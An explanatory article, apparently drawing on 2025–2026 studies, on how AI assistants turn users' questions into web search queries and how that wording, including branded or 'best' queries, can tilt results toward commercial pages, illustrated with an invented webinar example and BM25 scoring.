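# How AI assistants word their web searches, and how the wording affects what users are told

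## From a user's question to a search query

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a conversation. The model's knowledge stops at some date and has gaps, so developers have connected the assistants to web search. To search, an assistant writes its own query based on the user's message, sends it to a search engine, and draws on the pages it gets back to write its answer.

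The user does not choose the words of the assistant's search query and seldom reads them, but they largely determine which pages the assistant can use. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) describe search engines as now receiving two interleaved streams of queries, one from people and one from software. A person's message still usually starts the process, but language models increasingly split the request into several queries. They wrote that, as of February 2026, no dataset captured how such software generates its queries. Most of the direct evidence is therefore very recent.

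### The stages of a search

The assistant first decides whether to run a web search for a given message, a decision called search triggering. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on manually. The operator (the company that runs the assistant) influences the decision through harness instructions, which are standing instructions to the model that include when and how to use search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the search instructions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-chat, from a copy that circulates on the web. Under these instructions, the model should search for news, prices and other things that change quickly, and for recommendations that could lead the user to spend significant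 time or money. An assistant can also search when doing so does not improve the answer enough to justify it, which is called excessive search triggering.

The assistant next chooses the words to send to the search engine, a step called query formulation. In an example from OpenAI, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first send "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher had not typed "immunotherapy" or a year. CHS-114 is a drug whose name ChatGPT presumably found in the first results.

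Each such round of searching is called an iteration. Within a round, an assistant may also send several queries in parallel, a practice known as fan-out. Amani and colleagues collected real conversations from users of four assistants and found that ChatGPT and Grok often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time and relied on further rounds. For messages that led to a search, Grok averaged about 4.6 queries, ChatGPT 3.1 and Claude 1.8. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for programmers who build on Claude, Claude decides when to search and may search several times before its final answer. Programmers can cap the number of searches and limit which websites the results may come from.

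For each query the search engine returns a fairly short list of pages, on average about 14 addresses for ChatGPT and about 9 for Claude and Grok. Some models can then open a page or look for a phrase within it. Finally the assistant writes its answer and attaches citations, which are links to some of the pages. The citations cover only part of what the assistant received. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, ChatGPT cited about 13% of the addresses its searches had returned and Grok under 2%. The uncited pages may still have shaped the answers: for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims had support in a page that the assistant had retrieved but in none that it cited. (A language model did the matching of claims to pages. Its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators about 93% of the time, on a sample of only 30.)

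Anyone who wants to know how an assistant arrived at an answer needs the search trace, the record of the searches, queries, results and citations behind it. Some traces leave out the queries. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that the record of a search usually, but not always, includes them. Amani and colleagues had to leave DeepSeek out of their analysis of where query words come from because the data DeepSeek gives users does not include the queries.

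### What a person sees at a results page

People who use an ordinary search engine do most of the work of turning a question into a query themselves. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) describes the traditional output as a ranked list of roughly ten web pages, and cites earlier research in which people rarely looked past the tenth result and often not past the third. Even so, they know what they typed and can see what it brought up. If they wanted a manual and the page is full of shops, they notice at once and try other words.

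OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, which announced the feature in 2024, presented the end of this routine as the main benefit, contrasting the effort of running several searches and digging through links with simply asking a question. This does save effort, but digging through the links also showed people what kind of pages their query had produced. An assistant has to detect when a query has returned the wrong kind of pages, and the user sees one finished answer whether or not it does.

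The assistant may well read more widely than the person would have. In tests that Kirsten and colleagues ran in September 2025, on average 53% of the websites behind Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's results, did not appear in Google's own top ten for the same query. Users can check the cited pages, as OpenAI advises. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) reports some data on how often users look at anything outside the assistant, from a panel of consenting users in the United States and Great Britain followed through February 2026. About 34% of sessions with an assistant included no visit to a search engine or any other outside page that the tracking software could detect. The comparable figure for the same people's conventional search sessions was about 20%.

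Both researchers work for a vendor, Scrunch AI, and do not disclose the panel's size. The tracking software missed assistant use in mobile apps, and people may bring different needs to an assistant than to a search engine, so the gap does not show that assistants cause people to look around less. Still, it suggests that in a fair share of sessions the user has nothing to compare the answer with.

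### How common assistant searching has become

The best evidence on everyday use comes from data donation, in which researchers ask people to share a copy of the data that a company holds about them. European data protection law entitles people to that copy. Amani and colleagues gathered 171,264 conversations this way from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They counted in turns, each made up of a user's message and the assistant's reply.

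The share of turns with a web search rose over time on all four platforms. ChatGPT first used tools in 2023, and its searching has climbed steadily since. Grok's searches appear in the data in early 2026 and then increase quickly, and DeepSeek's rise sharply at about the same time. By early 2026, web search made up nearly all tool use on ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, while Claude continued to use other tools too.

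Over the whole period, the share of turns that included a search was about 6.1% for ChatGPT, 5.6% for Grok, 4.8% for DeepSeek and 2.6% for Claude. These averages include conversations from before search was common, so they understate the current rate, probably by a good deal for ChatGPT, where the donated histories go back to December 2022.

The rise also appears within individual topics, so a change in what people ask about does not seem to explain it. Newer models probably contribute, since models that reason at length before answering searched more often than those that do not, on the platforms where the comparison was possible. The donors are not a cross-section of the public. Most of the ChatGPT data comes from an earlier project, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and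 required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. 60% of them said they preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. The direction of the trend is fairly secure because it appears on four separate platforms, but the exact percentages describe heavy users.

Questions about travel, weather, shopping and events prompt the most searches, and questions about programming, mathematics and language the fewest. Sellers publish a great deal about travel and shopping, so if assistants' queries do favour sellers, this would affect subjects on which assistants search often. That is an inference from the topics, and Amani and colleagues did not measure whether queries favour sellers.

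### A webinar, free or paid

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant for a simple way to host a webinar. The user names a free service that a colleague recommended and says they will need to show slides from their own screen. The free service would be best for them if it can share a screen without extra software. A paid service certainly can. The choice therefore depends on whether the free service can too, which the assistant does not know.

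The assistant might search for "best webinar software 2026", or for the name of the free service followed by "share screen without download". Both are reasonable queries. The first would probably bring up sellers' pages and lists of recommended products, many of them affiliate lists, whose publishers earn a commission when a reader buys through their links. One of those lists might happen to mention what the free service can do. The second is a direct search for the missing fact, which a help page or forum post could supply in a line. If the assistant never finds that line, the user may pay for a subscription they do not need.

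Commercial content means pages whose publisher gains if the reader buys, such as seller pages, advertisements and affiliate lists. Decision-relevant information is information that could change which option is best for the user. A page can be both commercial and decision-relevant, or neither.

| Page | Commercial content | Decision-relevant for this user |
|---|---|---|
| The paid service's price page | Yes | Yes: a high price could make the free service best even with a download |
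| The paid service's page of customer praise | Yes | No |
| A forum post from someone who shared a screen on the free service | No | Yes |
| An encyclopaedia article on the history of webinars | No | No |

Counting seller pages would be a poor test of whether a search served the user, because sellers often publish the most exact information about their own products, as with the price page. Commercial bias therefore means only a systematic shift of queries towards commercial content that the user's intent does not explain and that comes at the expense of information relevant to the user's decision. One sign is a branded query, which names a company or product that the user did not name. A query naming the paid service would be branded, but one naming the free service would not, since the user brought that name up.

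Amani and colleagues wrote a scheme that sorts queries into four types by purpose, but it does not record whether a query left out something the user needed. One type, "commercial", covers research and comparison of products with a possible purchase in view. Their example is "best noise cancelling headphones", and "best webinar software 2026" would fall into the same type. The study does not report how many queries were of each type.

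### Holding the user's intent fixed

An assistant should search for products when a user wants to buy something, so a high share of commercial queries on one assistant could simply mean that its users shop more. A fixed-intent comparison rules out this explanation by keeping the user's need the same and changing one other thing, such as the model or its instructions.

Amani and colleagues compared how often different models decide to search. They sent the same 1,000 opening messages from the donated ChatGPT conversations, half of which had originally led to a search, to models from all four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Differences between users cannot explain that gap, but it could come from the models themselves or from their instructions. The researchers therefore also gave one OpenAI model's search instructions to another while keeping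 the messages the same.

The webinar case can be used to test wording in the same way. The tester would send the same message many times, change only the model or one line of the harness instructions, and see whether the queries shift from the free service's screen sharing towards general lists of products. The repetition is necessary because a language model's output varies from run to run. The message also has to state what the user needs, because "what should I use for a webinar?" could come from a company with a budget and no interest in free services, in which case the general query might be better.

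Even a clear result would leave the cause unknown. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), a study of how AI search treats well-known brands, uses "bias" to mean a measurable, systematic preference, and allows that such a preference may sometimes reflect better products. Used this way, the word does not imply wrongdoing. A pattern in the queries could come from the text the model learned from or from a badly drafted instruction, without anyone at the company wanting to mislead users. The paper also points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model the researchers could follow step by step, writes its first query before it receives any web result. Any bias in that query must therefore come from the conversation, the instructions or the model.

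## How assistants compose their queries

Amani and colleagues assembled the fullest record of how commercial assistants word their queries, a collection of conversations donated by 613 people. ChatGPT accounts for 143,730 of the 171,264 conversations, which came from 310 of the donors. About 100 people donated for each of Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with roughly 9,000 conversations per assistant. The researchers converted each company's export into a common format that lists the user's message, the queries, the URLs returned and the citations for each turn.

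Many turns with a search lack the queries. The ChatGPT data contains 42,273 turns with a search and 48,226 queries, with an average of 3.07 queries per message where queries were available. Dividing 48,226 by 3.07 suggests that queries are available for only about 15,700 turns, a little over a third. If the exports omit queries systematically, for instance for older models, the findings on ChatGPT's wording may not hold for the other turns. The DeepSeek figures are also doubtful, because the paper counts 4,092 DeepSeek queries but describes DeepSeek's data as not exposing them.

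In the experiment described earlier, the researchers sent the 1,000 opening messages to the models through the companies' programming interfaces, which software developers use, rather than through the apps. They had first excluded conversations containing personal information, using an automated filter and then reading the selected messages themselves. Because they sent only the first message of each conversation, the models had no earlier exchange to draw on, so the experiment reveals little about how an assistant uses what it already knows about a user.

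### From a long message to a short query

In the donated conversations, nearly 80% of user messages had more than 20 words, while almost all of the assistants' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. These queries were still longer than the ones people type into search engines, which earlier research found to be two to four words long.

Assistants cut less from requests that are already short. *A Picture of Agentic Search* tested small open models on standard sets of questions. On simple factual questions averaging 6.4 words, the models' queries averaged between 6.2 and 7.0 words. On multi-part questions averaging 15.7 words, they averaged between about 8 and 14. The models also used question words such as "what" and "how" 25 to 50% less often than the original questions did. About 5% of their queries had spelling mistakes, compared with 16% of the original questions.

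ChatGPT almost never searches the web using a user's exact question. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser while it works on an answer. They took 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, from a public collection of real requests, and asked most of them 20 times. They tested three "Instant" settings (quick answers) and one "Thinking" setting (longer reasoning first). The search query matched the question exactly in 5.5% of runs with GPT-5.2 Instant and in none with the three later settings.

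Assistants can also change the language of a question when they turn it into a search query. For Chinese questions, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in 67% and 70% of runs, respectively. A Chinese-speaking user who asks which product to buy might get an answer based on foreign shops and prices, although Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

Shortening a message means choosing which details to keep. In the webinar example, "best webinar software 2026" keeps only the topic and adds "best" and a year. The query with the free service's name and "share screen without download" is about as short but keeps the two details the choice depends on. Amani and colleagues measured the length of queries but did not record which of the user's requirements they kept, so their figures cannot separate these two kinds of shortening.

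The assistant often has to add words to follow-up messages before searching. If the user next asks "can it do that without a download?", the message alone doesn't show what "it" refers to. Rewriting such a message as a query that makes sense on its own is called conversational query reformulation. In *ConvSearch-R1*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on a test set of conversations in which each question has one passage labelled as the right one to find. When they sent users' messages to a standard keyword search engine as written, the right passage appeared in the top ten results for 4.0% of messages. When a small language model with no training for the task rewrote the messages, this rose to 8.6%. After training, the same model reached 59.6%.

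### Where the words come from

For the first queries in a search, Amani and colleagues traced about 30% of the words to the user's latest message and about 80% to the conversation history. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because a word can occur in both places. ChatGPT and Claude drew mainly on the history, and much less on the latest message or the model's own knowledge. Grok drew about equally on all three.

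Drawing on the conversation's history can help the user, since someone who mentioned a tight budget ten messages ago should not have to repeat it. But the history normally includes the assistant's own replies too. If the assistant suggested a paid webinar service earlier and then searches for it by name, the query is branded, yet a word count could attribute the name to the history even though the user never typed it. The share of a query's words that come from the history therefore does not show how closely the query follows the user's request.

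Words from the model's own knowledge made up a small share overall, though the share grew in later iterations. Even one added word, such as "best" or a product name, can change what kind of page the search returns.

In later iterations, an assistant can also take words from pages it has just found. Amani and colleagues' breakdown shows this mostly on Grok, although they describe it as a general trend. On ChatGPT and Claude, earlier results supplied only a marginal share of new words.

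*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, seems to point the other way. It analysed 14.44 million requests that outside software sent to an open search service for researchers between June and December 2025. On average, 54% of the words added from one query to the next had already appeared in text the service returned in that session. Some of the gap between the two studies may come from their different software, but much of it probably comes from the measure. The logs contain queries and results but no conversation with a user, so the 54% would include any added word that the user had typed if it also occurred in an earlier result. For example, a page about webinars will contain "screen" and "download" whether or not the query took those words from it. The 54% is better read as an upper limit on the share of added words that the software copied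 directly from earlier results.

### Parallel and successive queries

Some messages in the donated conversations led to well over 10 queries. Averages for a whole platform also hide large differences between its settings, as Jiang and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT show.

| ChatGPT setting | Queries per answer | Rounds of searching per answer | Share of answers with more than one round |
|---|---|---|---|
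| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.36 | 1.18 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 1.06 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 3.20 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 1.04 | 3.8% |

The rows for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are based on about 30 questions each, because OpenAI withdrew those settings before the researchers finished. The gap between the Thinking setting and the others is too large for the small samples to explain easily. When a user changes one menu setting, the assistant may send around ten times as many queries for the same question.

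When an assistant sends several queries in parallel, they often cover different sides of the request. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands become visible in AI search, gives the example of a user who wants a new mascara. The system searches both for what to look for in a mascara and for the best mascaras. A request for one accounting tool produces a query about the best tools and another about features and criteria. The study also found that assistants are especially likely to send several queries at once when the request is commercial.

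Judging an assistant by one query in a fan-out would therefore be unfair. If it searched for "best webinar software 2026" but also for the free service's screen sharing, the general query would do little harm. The concern is a fan-out in which the assistant never searches for the missing fact.

Google's Gemini appears to stay closer to the user's question than ChatGPT does. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), Gemini splits the question into about three sub-questions in natural language. These scored 0.78 for similarity in meaning to the original question, compared with 0.66 for ChatGPT's queries. Gemini rarely added a year (2%) or a brand (5%). The brand figure is one of the few direct measurements of how often an assistant's queries introduce a company or product, but it does not show whether those brands helped the user.

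The drawback of parallel queries is that the assistant writes all of them before it sees any results. An assistant that searches in rounds can try different words if, for example, its first query returns only shops. GPT-5.5 Instant searched a second time in under 4% of answers, so it rarely had the chance to do this.

GPT-5.4 Thinking searched more narrowly in later rounds. The share of queries restricted to a particular website rose from 25% in the first round to 55% afterwards, and the share containing an exact phrase in quotation marks rose from 1% to 23%. Only 13 of 4,077 later queries repeated an earlier one. The small open models in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, by contrast, tended to alternate between substantially new queries and ones they had already tried. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the later rounds improved the results, and they caution that narrower queries are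 not necessarily better.

### What "more specific" means

Amani and colleagues also found that queries became more specific over successive iterations. They had a language model score each query from 1 to 5 for how precisely it specified a time, a place and an entity, such as a product or an organisation. They then compared each query with the one before it, counting a rise in the score as one and no change or a fall as zero. A result of 40% therefore means that specificity rose in about 40% of the rewrites. Because falls count the same as no change, the result overstates the net change if assistants sometimes broaden a search.

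The scale for entities matters for commercial bias because an assistant can raise a query's specificity score just by adding a brand. "Laptop" scores 1, "gaming laptop" scores 2, "Dell laptop" scores 3 and "Dell XPS 15" scores 4. In the webinar case, replacing "webinar software" with the paid service's name would raise the score as much as replacing it with the free one's. Some of the growing specificity could come from branded queries, but the published figures do not show how much. The measure also does not record whether the user had mentioned the brand.

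A second scheme in the study's appendix sorts the changes between queries into four types. In *query rewriting*, the new query is clearer or less ambiguous than the old one. In *query expansion*, the new query adds terms, constraints or context. *Hybrid* changes do both, and *other* covers changes that bring no clear improvement. The researchers do not report how common each type was.

The labelling scheme includes an invented example to show the language model how to apply the labels. A user asks for the best laptops for programming. An early query repeats the request almost word for word, and a later one reads "macbook air m3 student programming battery life". The user mentioned neither MacBooks nor students. The example labels the change a hybrid, which counts as an improvement under the scheme's definitions. The example isn't evidence of what assistants do, but it shows that even a careful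 scheme can treat an unrequested brand as helpful detail.

### Instructions and memory

Operators can influence the wording of queries through their harness instructions, but little is publicly known about what those instructions contain on phrasing. The search instructions that Amani and colleagues reproduced for three OpenAI models specify when the model should search but not how it should phrase a query. The researchers were studying what triggers searches, so they may have left out instructions on phrasing.

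The companies' documentation adds few details. Neither OpenAI's example of the biotech researcher nor Anthropic's documentation for programmers includes a rule for when an assistant should name a product in its query or search for the "best" of something.

Some indirect evidence suggests that operators' software affects how assistants search. In the apps, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek all sent queries in parallel. When the researchers used the companies' models through the programming interfaces, only GPT-5.3 did so, and the others sent one query per iteration. Amani and colleagues think differing harness instructions are the likely reason. However, the models also differed. The donated Grok conversations came from several versions, including Grok 3 and Grok 4, whereas the experiment used Grok 4.3.

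The models sent different numbers of queries even for identical messages. When all four chose to search, GPT-5.3 sent 2.1 queries on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 2.9, DeepSeek's model sent 3.2, and Grok 4.3 sent 4.1. As with the decision to search, the difference could come from the models or their instructions.

Some assistants also have a memory feature, which keeps notes about a user between conversations. Amani and colleagues did not analyse it in depth. It could affect wording much as the conversation history does, but less visibly. If an assistant had a note that the webinar user runs a company, it might search for business software even though the current conversation never mentions a company. Someone reading the search trace could easily assume that the added word came from the model rather than from the stored notes.

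### What training rewards

A model also learns to write queries during training. The best-documented method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for web search in full.

Each attempt begins with a question. The model writes out its reasoning and, when it lacks some piece of knowledge, writes a query between two markers. The software around it runs the search, inserts the results into the text and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The training then aims to

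maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is the question and y is the whole attempt, including the reasoning, queries, search results and answer. The reward r is the attempt's score, and E is the average over many questions and attempts. The second part compares π, the model in training, with π₀, a fixed reference model. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ in what they would write, and β sets how heavily the training penalises that difference.

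The reward depends only on the final answer, and is 1 if that answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training ignores the retrieved text when adjusting the model, so the model learns from the queries and reasoning it wrote rather than learning to imitate the pages. With this reward, the method improved results over other ways of combining a model with search by 41% for a medium-sized open model and 20% for a smaller one.

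This objective does not depend on what kind of page supplied the answer. Suppose the model is asked what year a company launched its webinar service. In one attempt it searches for the company's sales page, and in another it searches for an encyclopaedia article. Both attempts give the right year, so both earn a reward of 1. Only the KL term can distinguish them, and it favours the attempt that the reference model would have been more likely to write. If the reference model already tended to add "best" or familiar brand names to its queries, the reward would not directly discourage the habit as long as the answers stayed correct, and the KL term would help to preserve it.

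Training could still indirectly change how many of the sources are commercial. The model would learn to write queries that find sellers' pages if those pages often contained the exact answers to the training questions, and to avoid them if they were often misleading. Which of these happens depends on the questions and the search engine. Jin and colleagues tested their models on factual questions with short, checkable answers. A question like "Which webinar service suits me?" has no single reference answer, so exact-match scoring cannot reward a model for finding the fact that would change the user's choice.

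Zhu and colleagues rewarded the search results and not the answer. Their model rewrites a message from a conversation, a search engine runs the new query, and the reward depends on where the labelled passage appears in the results:

| Outcome of the rewritten query | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passage ranked 1 to 10 | Between 2 and 1, highest for the top position |
| Passage ranked 11 to 100 | Between 1 and 0 |
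| Passage not in the top 100 | 0 |
| Output in the wrong format | −0.1 |

The model gets partial credit when the passage appears further down the results, which makes it easier to learn from early, poor attempts. The reward does not depend on who published the passage or whether the publisher would gain from a sale. If the labelled passage is on a seller's page, the model is rewarded for a query that finds that page. Any preference for or against commercial content would have to come from the people who labelled the passages.

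This training can also produce queries that suit the search engine better than a person's wording does. On a second set of conversations, the trained model's queries brought the right passage into the top ten results 77% of the time, compared with 63% for rewrites by people. The reward gave most credit for the top ten. Over the top hundred, the human rewrites did better, finding the passage 98.5% of the time compared with the model's 89%.

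*ReSearch* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to teach models to search, without giving them worked examples of reasoning to imitate. These are all research projects, and the companies behind commercial assistants may use other rewards, including some for reliable sources or satisfied users. The published objectives show only that a developer can train a model to be very good at finding correct answers without ever telling it to look for independent sources or for the facts a buyer needs.

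### What outsiders cannot determine

Both the model and the software around it, called the harness, shape the queries in a search trace. The harness supplies the instructions, decides how much of the conversation the model receives and may add remembered facts. It could also change the model's query before it reaches the search engine. Amani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour they observed may come from the platforms' harnesses and not from the models alone, and that they cannot fully determine whether a model took words from search results or would have used them anyway.

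Researchers have more control when they send the same messages through a programming interface, but the results only approximate the app's. Jiang and colleagues put their 80 questions to comparable OpenAI models through the interface, with web search on and no standing instructions of their own. The pages returned included only about 23% of those that ChatGPT's website cited for the same questions. The number of queries may also differ. GPT-5.3 averaged 2.1 queries per search through the interface in Amani and colleagues' experiment and 1.06 on the website, although the questions were different. The website can also switch models without notice, as it did in two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions, which moved to a fallback model after 14 and 16 successful runs.

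An assistant's queries also vary by chance. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that when ChatGPT was given the same question twice on the same day, only 2.7% of all the queries from the two runs appeared in both. A screenshot of a single query, whether strange or good, is therefore weak evidence about an assistant. A change in wording after a software update means little unless it exceeds the variation between ordinary runs.

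Open models make it easier to isolate the model's effect on wording, because researchers can keep the software fixed and change only the model. *A Picture of Agentic Search* includes two models of different sizes with the same search training. Both used the same search engine and were given the same multi-part questions. The smaller model's queries averaged about 14 words and the larger one's about 8.5. The model alone can apparently affect the wording considerably, but the smaller one searched only about 300 times across 7,400 questions, so the two averages cover different selections of questions.

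Only the operator of a commercial assistant can run the full version of this test, because only the operator can record exactly what the model received, what the model wrote and what the search engine received, and then change one of them at a time. Outsiders can compare complete products and try different instructions through the programming interfaces. They can establish that one product names more brands than another for the same request, but usually not whether the model or the operator's software added them.

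## How wording changes the results and the answer

A search engine usually receives only the query, not the conversation behind it. If the query leaves out something the user needs, the assistant can still look for it in the results, but the engine will have selected those results without taking it into account.

### How a search engine matches words to pages

Many search systems rank pages with a formula known as BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It scores a page by how often the words of the query occur on it, and gives rare words more weight than common ones:

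score = Σ IDF(t) · f(t) · (k + 1) / ( f(t) + k · (1 − b + b · L/A) )

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t) is the number of times t occurs on the page, L is the length of the page in words, and A is the average length of all pages in the collection. Common values for the settings k and b are 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is the weight for rarity. If the collection has N pages and n of them contain the word, then

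IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

Each repetition of a word on a page adds less to the page's score than the one before. With k at 1.2, a word can add at most 2.2 times its IDF, however often it occurs. The L/A term lowers the scores of long pages, which contain more words of every kind.

In the webinar example, suppose the free service has the invented name Larkcast. The assistant could send the general query "best webinar software 2026" or the specific query "larkcast share screen without download". The search engine has 1,000 pages with an average of 20 words, including these two:

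- Affiliate list: "Best webinar software 2026. We compared the best webinar software and picked five paid tools. Download a free trial today."
- Help page: "Larkcast help. To share your screen, open the webinar and press Share. It works in the browser without a download."

Both pages have 20 words, so length doesn't affect the comparison. A word adds its IDF to the score if it occurs once, and 1.375 times its IDF if it occurs twice. The number of pages containing each word is also invented.

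| Query word | Pages with the word | IDF | Affiliate list | Help page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 300 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0 |
| webinar | 50 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| software | 200 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 150 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Total, general query | | | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| larkcast | 2 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| share | 200 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.2 |
| screen | 100 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| without | 400 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| download | 150 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
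| Total, specific query | | | 1.9 | 13.3 |

The affiliate list ranks first for the general query, and the help page ranks first for the specific query. BM25 counts words regardless of their meaning in context, so the affiliate list gets 1.9 points on the specific query for the word "download", although on that page it refers to a trial of a paid product.

In this example, adding the free service's name to the general query would not move the help page above the affiliate list. For "larkcast best webinar software 2026", the help page's score would rise to 9.0, but the affiliate list would score 9.9. In a real collection, many affiliate lists might match the general words equally well and rank above the help page. An assistant that receives about ten results might then never see the help page.

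Besides counting words, commercial search engines compare meanings, typically by turning the query and each page into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts mean similar things. A page about presenting slides can then match a query about sharing a screen. Kirsten and colleagues say conventional engines rank pages mainly by relevance and the authority of the source, though recency, diversity and personalisation also play a part. Links from other websites are a classic sign of authority.

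When a search engine matches by meaning, the choice between synonyms matters less, but the engine cannot restore a detail that the query leaves out. For example, nothing in the meaning of "best webinar software 2026" points to Larkcast or to screen sharing.

### Many wordings for one need

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by describing one need to many people and comparing the queries they write. *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?* (2025) calls these alternative wordings query variants. In *UQV100* (2016), Bailey, Moffat and colleagues wrote 100 short stories, each describing a need. In one, the reader has long dreamed of a fishing holiday in Maryland, suspects it requires a licence and wants to know how to get one. The researchers used pronouns in the stories so that people would not just copy the last sentence into the search box.

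The 263 participants wrote 10,835 queries. After spelling correction, 5,764 different queries remained, an average of about 58 per information need. The fishing licence had 53, and the most common, "maryland fishing license", appeared only 14 times. Some people asked who can get a licence or whether one is necessary, which are slightly different questions from how to get one. People who read the same description had apparently focused on different parts of it.

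The researchers then ran the queries on a BM25 search engine over a large collection of web pages. Across the 100 needs, 2,741 different pages came first for at least one query, and 21,895 appeared in at least one top ten. That is about 27 different first results and 219 different top-ten results per need, compared with 1 and 10 if wording had made no difference.

In *Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations* (2017), the same researchers measured how similar the rankings were on five search systems. For each need, they merged the results of all the wordings into one reference ranking and compared each wording's own ranking with it, using a measure called rank-biased overlap:

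overlap = (1 − φ) · Σ φ^(d−1) · (share of pages in common among the top d)

The sum covers every depth d in the list, starting at 1. Here φ is set to 0.9, which gives the top of the list the most weight. Scores range from 0 for rankings with no page in common to 1 for identical rankings. The average was below 0.25 for about a quarter of the needs and above 0.5 for only about 12%.

Wording also affected how useful the results were. On one of the five systems, the average wording scored 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 1 that mainly rewards useful pages near the top. The most popular wording for each need scored 0.474, and the best one scored 0.712. The researchers picked the best wording after seeing the scores, so nobody could count on finding it in advance. Still, it shows how much better the same engine could do with a query someone had actually written. Their earlier study, *User Variability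 and IR System Evaluation* (2015), found that scores varied at least as much between wordings on one system as between systems given the same wording.

In the 2017 study, combining the results of two wordings instead of using one raised the score on all four measures. On a measure that also gives credit for useful pages further down the list, combining all the wordings scored 0.554, compared with 0.503 for the best single wording. This supports fan-out, but these wordings came from many different people. A single model may write parallel queries that resemble each other more and therefore add less.

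Two lists of results can also get the same relevance score yet differ in a way that matters for commercial bias. Bailey and colleagues imagine someone looking for reliable newspapers who tries two wordings. One returns the *Guardian*, *Die Zeit*, the *Financial Times* and the *Washington Post*, and the other returns four different newspapers that are equally good. Both lists would get the same score. Similarly, a list of sellers' pages and a list of independent tests could both count as highly relevant to "webinar software".

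These experiments are the clearest evidence that wording alone can change the results. The researchers ran queries written by people through research search engines on a fixed collection of web pages from 2012, so the exact figures probably do not apply to today's assistants. They also did not record whether a page was commercial.

### What searches for the "best" product return

Better evidence on commercial pages comes from "best [product]" queries, like the general query in the webinar example. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues sent 7,392 such queries, from "best headphones" to "best anvils", to Startpage (which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They repeated the searches for about a year, until September 2023, and checked the top 20 results for affiliate links. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search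 engine that ranks pages with BM25.

| Source of the pages | Pages with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| Startpage (Google) | 29% |
| ChatNoir (BM25) | 18% |
| Collection of popular web pages behind ChatNoir | 2.35% |

Even simple word matching produced a share of affiliate pages nearly eight times as high as in the whole collection. Some of that increase must come from asking about products at all, and the study cannot separate the effect of the topic from that of the word "best". The share was higher still on the commercial engines, perhaps partly because publishers design affiliate pages to rank well on Google and Bing, and because those engines search a larger and more current web than ChatNoir does.

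Pages near the top of the results had the most affiliate links on average. This could matter for assistants, which receive a fairly short list of results, but an average across millions of results does not predict where any particular page will rank. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler and more repetitive text, which the researchers consider a sign of lower quality.

ChatNoir returned a lower share of affiliate pages, but its results were no less commercial overall. Half of the 30 websites that appeared most often in its results were online shops. For Startpage, about a third were shops and another third were magazines, many of which review products as a sideline. Counting only affiliate links would therefore miss much of the commercial content.

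The figures are three years old, and the search engines were changing even then. Updates to Google's ranking removed some affiliate spam, but it slowly returned. Between February and August 2023, Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70%. The study used only one form of query, so it does not show whether a narrower question about the same products would have returned fewer affiliate pages.

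It is also unclear how well findings about Google apply to assistants. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, gave 1,000 requests such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones" to four AI systems with web search and compared the websites they cited with Google's top ten. On average, the websites in both lists made up 4% of those in either list for GPT-4o, 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. Assistants may therefore find more or less affiliate content than a person using Google.

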